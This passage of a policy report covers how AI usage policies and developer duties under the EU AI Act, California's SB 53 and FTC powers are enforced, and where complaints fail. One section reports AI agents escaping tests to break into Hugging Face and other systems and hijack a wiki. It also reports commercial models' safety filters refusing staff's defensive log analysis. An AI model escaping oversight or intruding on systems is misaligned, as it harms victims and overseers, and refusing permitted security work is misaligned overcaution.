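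When developers built a model into an application, they replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one, which allows almost any use, in 35.5% of cases. Where the model had an AI-specific licence that forbids particular uses, developers kept a licence of that kind in only 0.4% of cases. They kept terms against commercial use in 6.7%. A prototype tool built for the study, which suggests compatible licences, could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications. Most of these developers could therefore have complied by choosing a different licence, which suggests carelessness or ignorance more than a real clash of obligations.

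The percentages don't show how many people put a model to a forbidden use. A developer can drop the clause against military applications from a recipe app and harm nobody. Some of the cases may not be breaches either, because a program that only fetches the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it may never distribute the model itself. Jewitt and colleagues say they used a formal test suited to large numbers and do not offer a definitive legal reading. AI-specific licences commonly require developers to pass on the original terms. The harm when developers don't is that the next user sees a permissive licence and has no reason to suspect that any use is off limits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found the same drift from restrictive towards more open licences among two million models, as people adapted one model into another.

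Licensors can find missing licence terms by searching public code, but finding a forbidden use usually takes luck. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutes, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and decision-making, although Llama's terms prohibited military use. Reuters could report this because the researchers had described their work in an academic paper in June 2024.

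Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and against its acceptable use policy. It had no account to close and could not recall the copy. It also played down the harm, saying that the version was outdated and that China was investing heavily in its own AI. That was a fair point about this model, since the researchers had added only about 100,000 military dialogue records, but it does not cover military users who publish no papers. Within days Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, allowing the US military a kind of use that it forbade to the Chinese military.

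### Reports from outside

People harmed by AI misuse can seldom identify the model involved, so most useful reports come from others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT to support investment, romance and gambling frauds, which OpenAI found after a lead from WhatsApp. Each company could see a different part of such a fraud. The same is true of AI companies, because offenders may use different models at different stages of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes.

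Ordinary users can report answers they have seen, using a button or a web form. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's form for EU users. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 ChatGPT answers about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. Over two weeks OpenAI replied to one report, without indicating which, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test used only one account, and it counted replies, so OpenAI may have acted on some reports without answering. But users who get no reply have little reason to report again.

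Researchers who find flaws in AI systems also have trouble reporting them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers did not know that the channels existed. Those who did had to work out which flaws each one accepted, and only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but most identified the model only by name. To trace a problem, developers also need the model's version and the product and country in which the person used it.

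A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's, but Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A researcher who wants to warn every affected company therefore has to fill in a form for each. Few reporting channels give guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be a crime to possess even as evidence.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI in response. It is a single form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces a standard report that the researcher can download or send to several developers, agencies and databases at once, and it directs anyone with child abuse material to the proper authorities instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. Longpre's team tried early versions with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

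It also does little for the rejected applicant, because its automatic routing depends on the reporter identifying the system, which she can't do. An incident database could accept her account, which would be useful if many similar accounts accumulated, but no developer could use it to look up her case.

Sites that distribute models also receive complaints. Hugging Face kept a public list of takedown requests from governments and industry, which had ten entries by November 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). At least one removal was based on the project's own licence. Someone could ask the site to remove a model that makes pictures of her if she knew where the model was, but removal would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

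### Why a company may not act on what it sees

Under its policy, OpenAI may withhold access from users who break the rules, but like other companies' policies, it does not promise outsiders that this will happen. A breach may also come from a high-paying customer. If a vendor pays an AI company $1 million a year and a few of the vendor's users do something forbidden, cutting off the vendor costs the company that revenue, and the vendor can switch to a competitor the same week.

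Companies enforce some terms to protect themselves. OpenAI's November revision adds detailed wording against using its models' output to train competing models. OpenAI is harmed when someone breaks that rule, and it holds the records, so it has the motive and the means to act. When an employer rejects job applicants without human review, the harm falls on the applicants rather than on OpenAI.

Reviewing flagged users also takes a lot of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others would flag 900 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, human review would take nearly 17,000 hours.

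In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user's account. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff reviewed the account and banned it for violating the usage policy. They did not tell the police because they had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and finally herself. OpenAI learned of her second ChatGPT account only after the authorities released her name.

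The people at the school could not have complained beforehand, because they could not see what she was typing. OpenAI had the information, but its process failed at the last step, when it decided what to do. Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 more people who were at the school sued in September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports their allegation that the investigators recommended calling the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says its global affairs chief had no part in the decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

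Lawsuits and bad publicity give companies a reason to act that the policy alone doesn't. By Bond's count, people had already filed more than 30 other suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. But liability that depends on knowledge can discourage a company from looking. The Tumbler Ridge suits rely heavily on OpenAI having found the account, and a company that checked nothing could not face that accusation. *Viacom* similarly left video sites with little legal reason to search for pirated clips. Courts could remove this advantage by holding companies responsible for failing to take reasonable care to look.

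Outsiders still depend on the company for evidence. When British Columbia announced its own suit against OpenAI in September, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the killer's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The suit may force OpenAI to hand it over, as *Bartz* forced Anthropic to hand over its download records.

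### Privacy and wrongful bans

The case for more monitoring is strongest where the victims cannot complain and the harm cannot be undone. The case against it concerns the 100,000 harmless users in the invented example. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and violent thoughts they will never act on, and each wrong flag could let a stranger read the conversation. If the company passed every flag to the police, they would investigate more than 100 harmless people for each dangerous one.

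OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so that staff can refer a user to the police even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. The company says it would now report the Tumbler Ridge account. Under the looser standard, the police will also visit the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting. O'Leary promised transparency about such referrals. OpenAI's published figures for the first half of 2026 include 794 government requests for user data, but not the number of users OpenAI itself reported to the police.

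Wrongful bans are easier to see, because the banned user knows about the ban. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. That is 0.4% of its 11.4 million bans, but more than 10% of the appeals. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. The true number is probably much lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but 42,000 is close to a minimum. YouTube's Content ID figures leave the same uncertainty about claims that uploaders never dispute.

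A ban can be a minor nuisance, or it can cut someone off from a tool they need for work. Companies seem to need to share more flags with competitors to fight scams, but this could spread one company's mistake to all of them. Companies can reduce the harm without detecting less misuse if they give reasons for bans, have a person hear appeals, and warn users in doubtful cases before banning them. Someone outside the company needs to check whether they do this well. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, complained to Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.

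In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and gives approved researchers access to data. This oversight will begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission did so because ChatGPT works as a search engine. It is still unclear how far the auditors can look into ordinary conversations, where most of the forbidden uses would be.

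## Complaints against AI developers in the European Union and California

A usage policy governs what customers do with a model, while the European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, govern developers, including how they test a model before release and what they do when something goes wrong. Staff at the company know whether it ran a test, but customers cannot tell from the finished model.

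The AI Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose models. ChatGPT is a system, a product that people use, and it runs on a general-purpose model that other companies can also build into their products. Articles 53 to 55 set the main duties for companies that provide such models. These providers must keep technical documentation, give certain information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties and has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

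### Three channels to the AI Office

Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Since then, people and firms have had three ways to report a suspected breach to the AI Office.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | By name? | What the AI Office owes in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General complaint (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not Articles 53 to 55 | Yes | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside its remit |
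| Downstream complaint (Article 89(2)) | Firms whose AI system uses another company's general-purpose model | Articles 53 to 55 | Yes | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside its remit or ineligible |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider | General-purpose models and the AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Only if they wish | Confirmation within 7 working days, a decision on whether it can handle the case within 14, and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases |

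The general complaint is open to the most people but gives them the fewest rights. Under Article 85, which Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance* reproduces, anyone with "grounds to consider" that there has been a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not oblige it to investigate, report progress or explain a decision to do nothing. The 2026 amendments kept this wording, as EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties* shows.

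The amendments changed which authority handles many of these complaints. According to PPC Land, the AI Office now exclusively supervises most systems whose maker also made the underlying model, as well as AI systems inside the largest platforms, such as Instagram, YouTube and LinkedIn. Complaints about ChatGPT or an AI feature on TikTok therefore go to the AI Office in Brussels, while those about other systems go to national authorities.

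If the rejected New York applicant lived in Munich, and the employer had scored her with a vendor's product built on an OpenAI model, she would normally have to complain to the German authority. Her complaint would also be too early, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, do not apply until December 2027. National enforcement has been slow to start. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

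The general complaint works best for breaches that people can see. Since August 2026 chatbots have had to make clear that they are machines, and any user can notice if one doesn't. The Act's ban on tools that make sexual images of real people without consent has applied since 2 December. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers general image tools if they predictably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A deepfake victim could report the tool if she knew which one had made the image.

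The downstream channel is for firms like the vendor of the CV scorer. Such a firm is entitled to information about the model it builds on, so it can tell when the provider has not supplied it, much as the underpaid cook can check her payslip. To complain, it must send a signed form that explains why it qualifies and gives enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But it knows little about the provider's safety evaluations, because the Act requires providers to give their full technical documentation to the AI Office on request, not to their customers.

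A firm may also hesitate to accuse its own supplier. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after it closes a file, and that the accused company can see the file to defend itself. A vendor whose only product runs on one company's model might fear that complaining would bring slower support or a higher price at the next renewal. Labour law forbids employers to punish workers for complaining, but a business customer may have little protection beyond its contract.

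The people who know most are inside the company, and the Commission launched the whistleblower tool for them in November 2025. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can answer the AI Office's questions anonymously through a secure inbox. They are the only one of the three groups with a fixed date by which they should hear what happened.

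Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has automatically covered reports about the AI Act. If a worker shows that she reported a breach and was then mistreated, her employer must prove that it had another reason for the treatment. But these protections work through the national laws of EU countries, so they probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Anonymity may help her more, unless so few people knew about the breach that the company can guess who reported it.

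### A skipped safety evaluation

Suppose a chemistry teacher in Lyon reads the safety report a developer published with its newest model. Reports on its earlier models included results from tests of whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The new report has none, and the company released the model unusually quickly. She suspects the company skipped an evaluation that Article 55 required.

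Someone who wants to complain that a developer has not evaluated its general-purpose AI model may be willing to give her name on the AI Office's general complaint form, but the European Commission tells people not to use that form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the EU AI Act. Article 85 gives people a right to complain about any infringement of the Act to market surveillance authorities, but those authorities supervise AI systems. The Commission supervises general-purpose models under separate provisions, which give only downstream providers a right to complain. If she complained about the developer's chatbot instead, the AI Office could reply that the duty to evaluate applies to the model inside it.

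She cannot use the other two channels either, because she runs no business that uses the model and has no professional link to the developer. She could write an ordinary letter, which the AI Office need not answer. She could try to persuade the Act's scientific panel of independent experts to issue a formal alert, which would allow the Commission to demand documents and evaluate the model. An alert needs a majority vote of the panel and must include reasons and relevant facts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. She could also put a simple chatbot built on the model on the European market and claim to be a downstream provider. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept such a complaint, but a consumer group with a programmer could test this at little expense.

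There is a reasonable case for excluding her. Her only evidence is a gap in a document, and the company may have run the tests and decided that publishing the results was dangerous. If anyone could file suspicions like hers, a small office might spend much of its time on them. But the office could settle her question by asking the company for one document, and she may be the only person outside the company who noticed the gap.

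The exclusion is harder to defend for breaches that are visible from outside. A novelist who looks for a developer's summary of its training data and finds none has good evidence of a breach, but she cannot report it through the general form either. If the developer has signed the EU's code of practice, she can complain to the developer itself through its copyright contact.

### The right to complain about personal data

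European data protection law treats complainants much better. Under Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their personal data can complain to a data protection authority, including the one where they live or work. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell the complainant about the progress and outcome. If it ignores the complaint or gives no update within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court. Complainants can also challenge its decision in court, and a non-profit organisation can act for them.

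People have used this right against AI developers. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. He found the error himself by typing in his own name. If a developer skips a safety evaluation, the teacher in Lyon cannot complain under Article 77, because skipping it does not in itself misuse her personal data.

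Even with the stronger right, a complaint can take years. On 25 May 2018, the day the regulation took effect, noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram. Ireland's authority, which handles cases against Meta for the whole EU, announced its decisions more than four and a half years later, in January 2023, and fined the company €390 million. In May 2023 noyb said that about 85% of its more than 800 complaints were still undecided. Hundreds of these were similar complaints about cookie banners, filed in batches, so the figure may overstate the delay for an ordinary complainant. The EU has since set a 15-month limit for most cross-border investigations, which will apply from 2027.

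Authorities also cannot easily turn away people who complain often. An Austrian had sent the authority 77 similar complaints in about 20 months, and in January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the number alone did not justify a refusal. The authority had to show that the person intended to abuse the right to complain.

Staff who must handle every complaint have less time to look for breaches that nobody reports. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed officials from data protection authorities for a 2024 report and found that the volume of complaints left many authorities little capacity to start their own investigations. If the AI Office gave the teacher rights like those in Article 77, it might have the same problem. A duty only to give a short reason for each refusal would take less time and still tell her whether anyone had looked at her complaint.

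### Requests that need no complaint

The AI Office can act without a complaint. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

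Most of the companies had to explain how they follow copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office could find the missing summaries with little effort, and without waiting for a complaint, by checking companies' websites, just as FTC staff could see which nudify services had no removal form.

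Some providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen asked how they protect a model from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. If the teacher's developer was among these providers, the AI Office could learn in one exchange what the teacher had no way to find out, although it would be relying on the company's own answer.

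If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order changes, and fine a company that breaches the main duties up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Whether such a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has annual sales of €10 billion, so the maximum fine is €300 million. If skipping an evaluation saves only €3 million in staff time, the fine deters if the chance of paying it is above 1%. But if skipping the evaluation also brings the release forward by a month, and that month is worth €150 million, the chance would have to be above 50%. An authority that relies on outsiders to notice the omission is unlikely to impose fines that often.

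The AI Office is small for the job. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. At the end of July the Commission said it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, Associated Press). Still, a few dozen specialists can question a few dozen companies, and even fewer companies have the most advanced models. New York's labour and hiring enforcers have far more employers to check.

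Checking the answers is a larger difficulty. In November 2026, three civil society groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results and the amount of computing power used (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An inspector who only reads what companies send in may do no better than the New York department did with the 32 published bias audits.

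### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. It knew the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. But it did not know which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent ran on models it had been testing.

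Hugging Face was better equipped than most victims, with its own security team and a record of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but it could not trace the harm to a company. The safety filters of leading commercial models also blocked its staff from using those models to analyse the records, so they ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without that analysis. If OpenAI had not identified the attack and had said nothing, Hugging Face might have had a police report about an unknown attacker but no company to name in a complaint.

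At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to 高. The officials were better placed than Benifei to know when the Commission heard, but they did not say how far in advance the companies had told them.

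Another incident had no victim likely to notice it. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters established that its leadership had known for weeks before then. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that self-reporting fails when a provider does not notice an incident. It can also fail when the provider knows about an incident but delays reporting it.

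OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesman would not say when. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents on the wiki stole nothing and caused no measured harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if either did.

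In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU. It is also asking how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

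It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both companies' agents escaped from tests, and OpenAI has described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as an internal research model that it never released. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

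The Commission may have a better argument about models already on sale. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was also involved in the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had already released Sol, the Commission could argue that the company had failed to assess and reduce a released model's risks, even if the failure was discovered elsewhere. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same people expected formal investigations to open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

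If the exemption does apply, the organisations the agents attacked could still use other laws, such as those on computer misuse and negligence. To do so, they would need to know whose agents had attacked them, which Hugging Face learned from OpenAI.

### SB 53 and the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large AI developers must publish a framework explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must follow that framework and may not make misleading statements about it. Because the law lets each company decide most of the framework's content, a breach usually means that a company has not done what it said it would do.

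Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law creates no similar channel for reporting that a company has ignored its safety framework, though anyone can write to the Attorney General. The law also protects employees who report violations if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may cover an engineer but not a colleague in sales who learns of the same violation.

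The law's requirements soon allowed an outside group to check whether OpenAI was following its own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, which Sam Altman said was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, compared the framework with the safety report published with the model. It concluded that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards that the framework required at that level against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

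The argument is that the framework requires these safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, that GPT-5.3-Codex is such a model, and that OpenAI released it without them. OpenAI accepted that the model has high cybersecurity risk and did not claim to have put the safeguards in place. But it said that the framework requires them only when that risk occurs together with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex did not have. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report.

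Outsiders can judge the wording as well as anyone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. But if OpenAI is right about the wording, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence on that. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced model already led the world on a benchmark of autonomous work. That score is a fair reason for doubt, but it does not show whether the newer model crosses a threshold that OpenAI defined for itself.

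OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the document that accompanied the release, when the model was already going to customers. If a company can wait until then to settle an ambiguity in its own favour, the framework restrains it very little. The Attorney General could reasonably treat a good-faith misreading more leniently than a deliberate breach, but still insist that companies clarify their frameworks before relying on the new meaning.

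Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law demands so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it is honest about the plan. That freedom gives companies a reason to write vague plans. A small non-profit can compare two documents and allege a breach if the plan sets exact thresholds, but not if it promises only "appropriate" safeguards. New York employers with poor bias audit results have a similar reason not to disclose them.

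After The Midas Project made a detailed public allegation, the Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office has good reason to stay silent, because news of an investigation can damage a company that did nothing wrong. But a watchdog that gets no explanation cannot tell whether the office rejected its reading of the law, lacked evidence or never looked, so it learns little about how to improve its next complaint.

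### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC can investigate AI developers without an AI-specific law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in almost every industry, and the agency can demand documents and testimony before anyone has proved a violation. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began in the summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

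With a subpoena, the FTC can overcome the obstacle that stopped the Midas Project. It can ask for internal test results and the messages in which staff discussed them, instead of relying on what a company has chosen to publish. It can also act without a complaint from a victim. Nor does it have to settle whether the EU's research exemption applies, because a company's statements to customers about its safety work can be deceptive whether or not the model was on sale.

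The FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices has limits that a specific duty would not have. A company that promises nothing about testing is hard to accuse of deception. To show unfairness, the FTC must prove that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A skipped evaluation that has not yet hurt anyone may not meet that test. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

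The FTC also chooses its own targets, so it can investigate harms nobody has noticed. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether it picked a company because of evidence or politics. Suspicion of a political motive is easy to understand in Anthropic's case, since the company has been in a public dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A named customer's complaint can also be biased, but it at least records a reason that a court or journalist can check.

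## Who pays for detection, which harms escape, and whether complaints can scale

The FTC can investigate a company without waiting for a complaint, but it has the staff to pursue only a few at a time. Under most of the other rules, someone has to find the breach first, often the person it harmed. The table compares the seven cases. Wage violations and hiring software have separate rows because a cook with a payslip can detect a breach much more easily than a rejected applicant can.

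| Case | Who must find the breach | Can the harmed person notice it? | What a complaint obliges anyone to do | Known complaint or removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright material uploaded online | The owner | Yes, if she comes across the copy | The host must remove the copy quickly or risk losing its legal protection | X removed 25 of 25 test posts |
| Works copied to train AI | The owner | Rarely | Developers that signed the EU code must handle well-supported complaints | 1.3% of websites in five countries opted out in advance |
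| Unpaid wages | The worker | Usually | The agency may decline to investigate | 1.4% of affected US shop and restaurant workers went to an agency |
| Hiring software in New York | The applicant | Almost never | The city decides whether to investigate | Two complaints in two years |
| Sexual deepfakes | The person shown | Yes in public posts, rarely in private groups | The platform must remove the image within 48 hours | Before the US law, X removed none of 25 test posts |
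| Scam advertisements | The victim | Usually, but only after paying | British banks must refund most bank-transfer victims; the platform pays nothing | Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages in 2023 |
| AI usage policies | The AI company, if it runs the model itself | She may notice the harm but seldom which model caused it | Nothing under the policy itself | OpenAI replied to one of 20 test reports |
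| Duties of AI developers | Regulators, staff and business customers | Almost never | The EU owes whistleblowers feedback, but most others only a reference number | None known |

The rates measure different things, and several come from small tests, so they cannot rank the cases precisely. They do show that people who notice a harm often don't report it. The cook knows that her pay is short, but few workers like her go to an agency. Complaints work best where the person who receives one has something to lose by ignoring it.

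### Why large copyright owners do best

A film studio can see a pirated copy because the uploader wants an audience. It can also threaten a host that ignores its notice, because US law lets the studio claim large damages without proving a loss. The researchers who reported nude pictures on X as privacy violations could see the posts, but X risked nothing by ignoring them. The writers who sued Anthropic in *Bartz* could threaten it with the same damages as a studio, but they could not see most of the copying until their lawsuit gave them access to the company's records.

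Studios also benefit because searching has a high fixed cost and a low cost per copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a studio spends $1 million a year on software and staff and sends ten million notices, at ten cents each. If a photographer takes an hour to find one copy and write a notice, and values that hour at $30, the notice costs 300 times as much. Content ID widens the gap because YouTube admits few small owners to the program.

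Money would not help the rejected applicant in the same way, since she does not know there is anything to look for. The same is true of a woman whose picture circulates in a private group, and of the public when a developer skips a safety test. Other harms escape enforcement even though the victim knows about them, because complaining isn't worth it or could get the victim punished.

### What it means for complaints to scale

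Bridy (2011), in *Is Online Copyright Enforcement Scalable?*, uses Wikipedia's definition of a scalable system as one that is "suitably efficient and practical when applied to large situations", and concludes that notice and takedown meets it for files on a host's servers. Viacom spent months collecting about 100,000 videos on YouTube and listed them in a single notice on 2 February 2007. YouTube had removed almost all of them by the next business day.

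The same procedure failed for file sharing. In a network such as BitTorrent, users download pieces of a film from one another's computers, so no central server holds a copy that a company could delete. The internet provider only carries the traffic. Copyright owners turned to mass lawsuits against unnamed users, which Bridy calls a dysfunctional workaround. Open-weight models pose much the same problem for AI companies.

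The Viacom example shows how fast a host can remove files after somebody has found them, but finding them took Viacom months. YouTube could remove the videos quickly partly because it did not have to decide whether each one infringed. Bridy counts wrongful removals as a drawback of this speed. Complaints about unpaid wages can't be handled this way, because an investigator has to read the records and hear both sides before ordering an employer to pay. The number of wage complaints an agency can handle therefore grows only about as fast as its staff.

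### Three pressures from AI

AI can increase the number of breaches, as Grok did with sexualised images. In the invented example, 1,000 breaches led to 20 complaints, and the enforcer acted on ten. If breaches rise to 10,000 and the enforcer can still act on ten, the chance of a penalty falls from 1% to 0.1%. To deter the same offender, the penalty would have to rise from 100 times the gain to 1,000 times.

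AI can also make breaches harder to trace. Even Hugging Face, with its own security team, didn't know whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If the share of victims who can trace a harm falls from 50% to 10%, complaints in the invented chain fall from 20 to four, with no change in the number of breaches.

The third pressure raises the number of complaints, because a chatbot can tell people where to complain and write the letter for them. If the share of people who know the rule and the channel doubles to 80%, and the share of them who file triples to 60%, complaints rise from 20 to 120. If tracing also becomes harder, they rise only to 24. An authority that received 24 complaints instead of 20 would have little reason to think anything had changed.

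### Complaints written with AI

Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before. These include requests for advice, and 3,385 went on to the formal complaint process, 27% more than in 2024. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), many complainants used AI, which made their documents longer and more complex. The authority closed 11,734 cases, only 12% more than in 2024, and took longer to respond. According to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission* (2026), it was on course for more than 20,000 cases in 2026, and some people had pasted their chatbot instructions into the complaint form.

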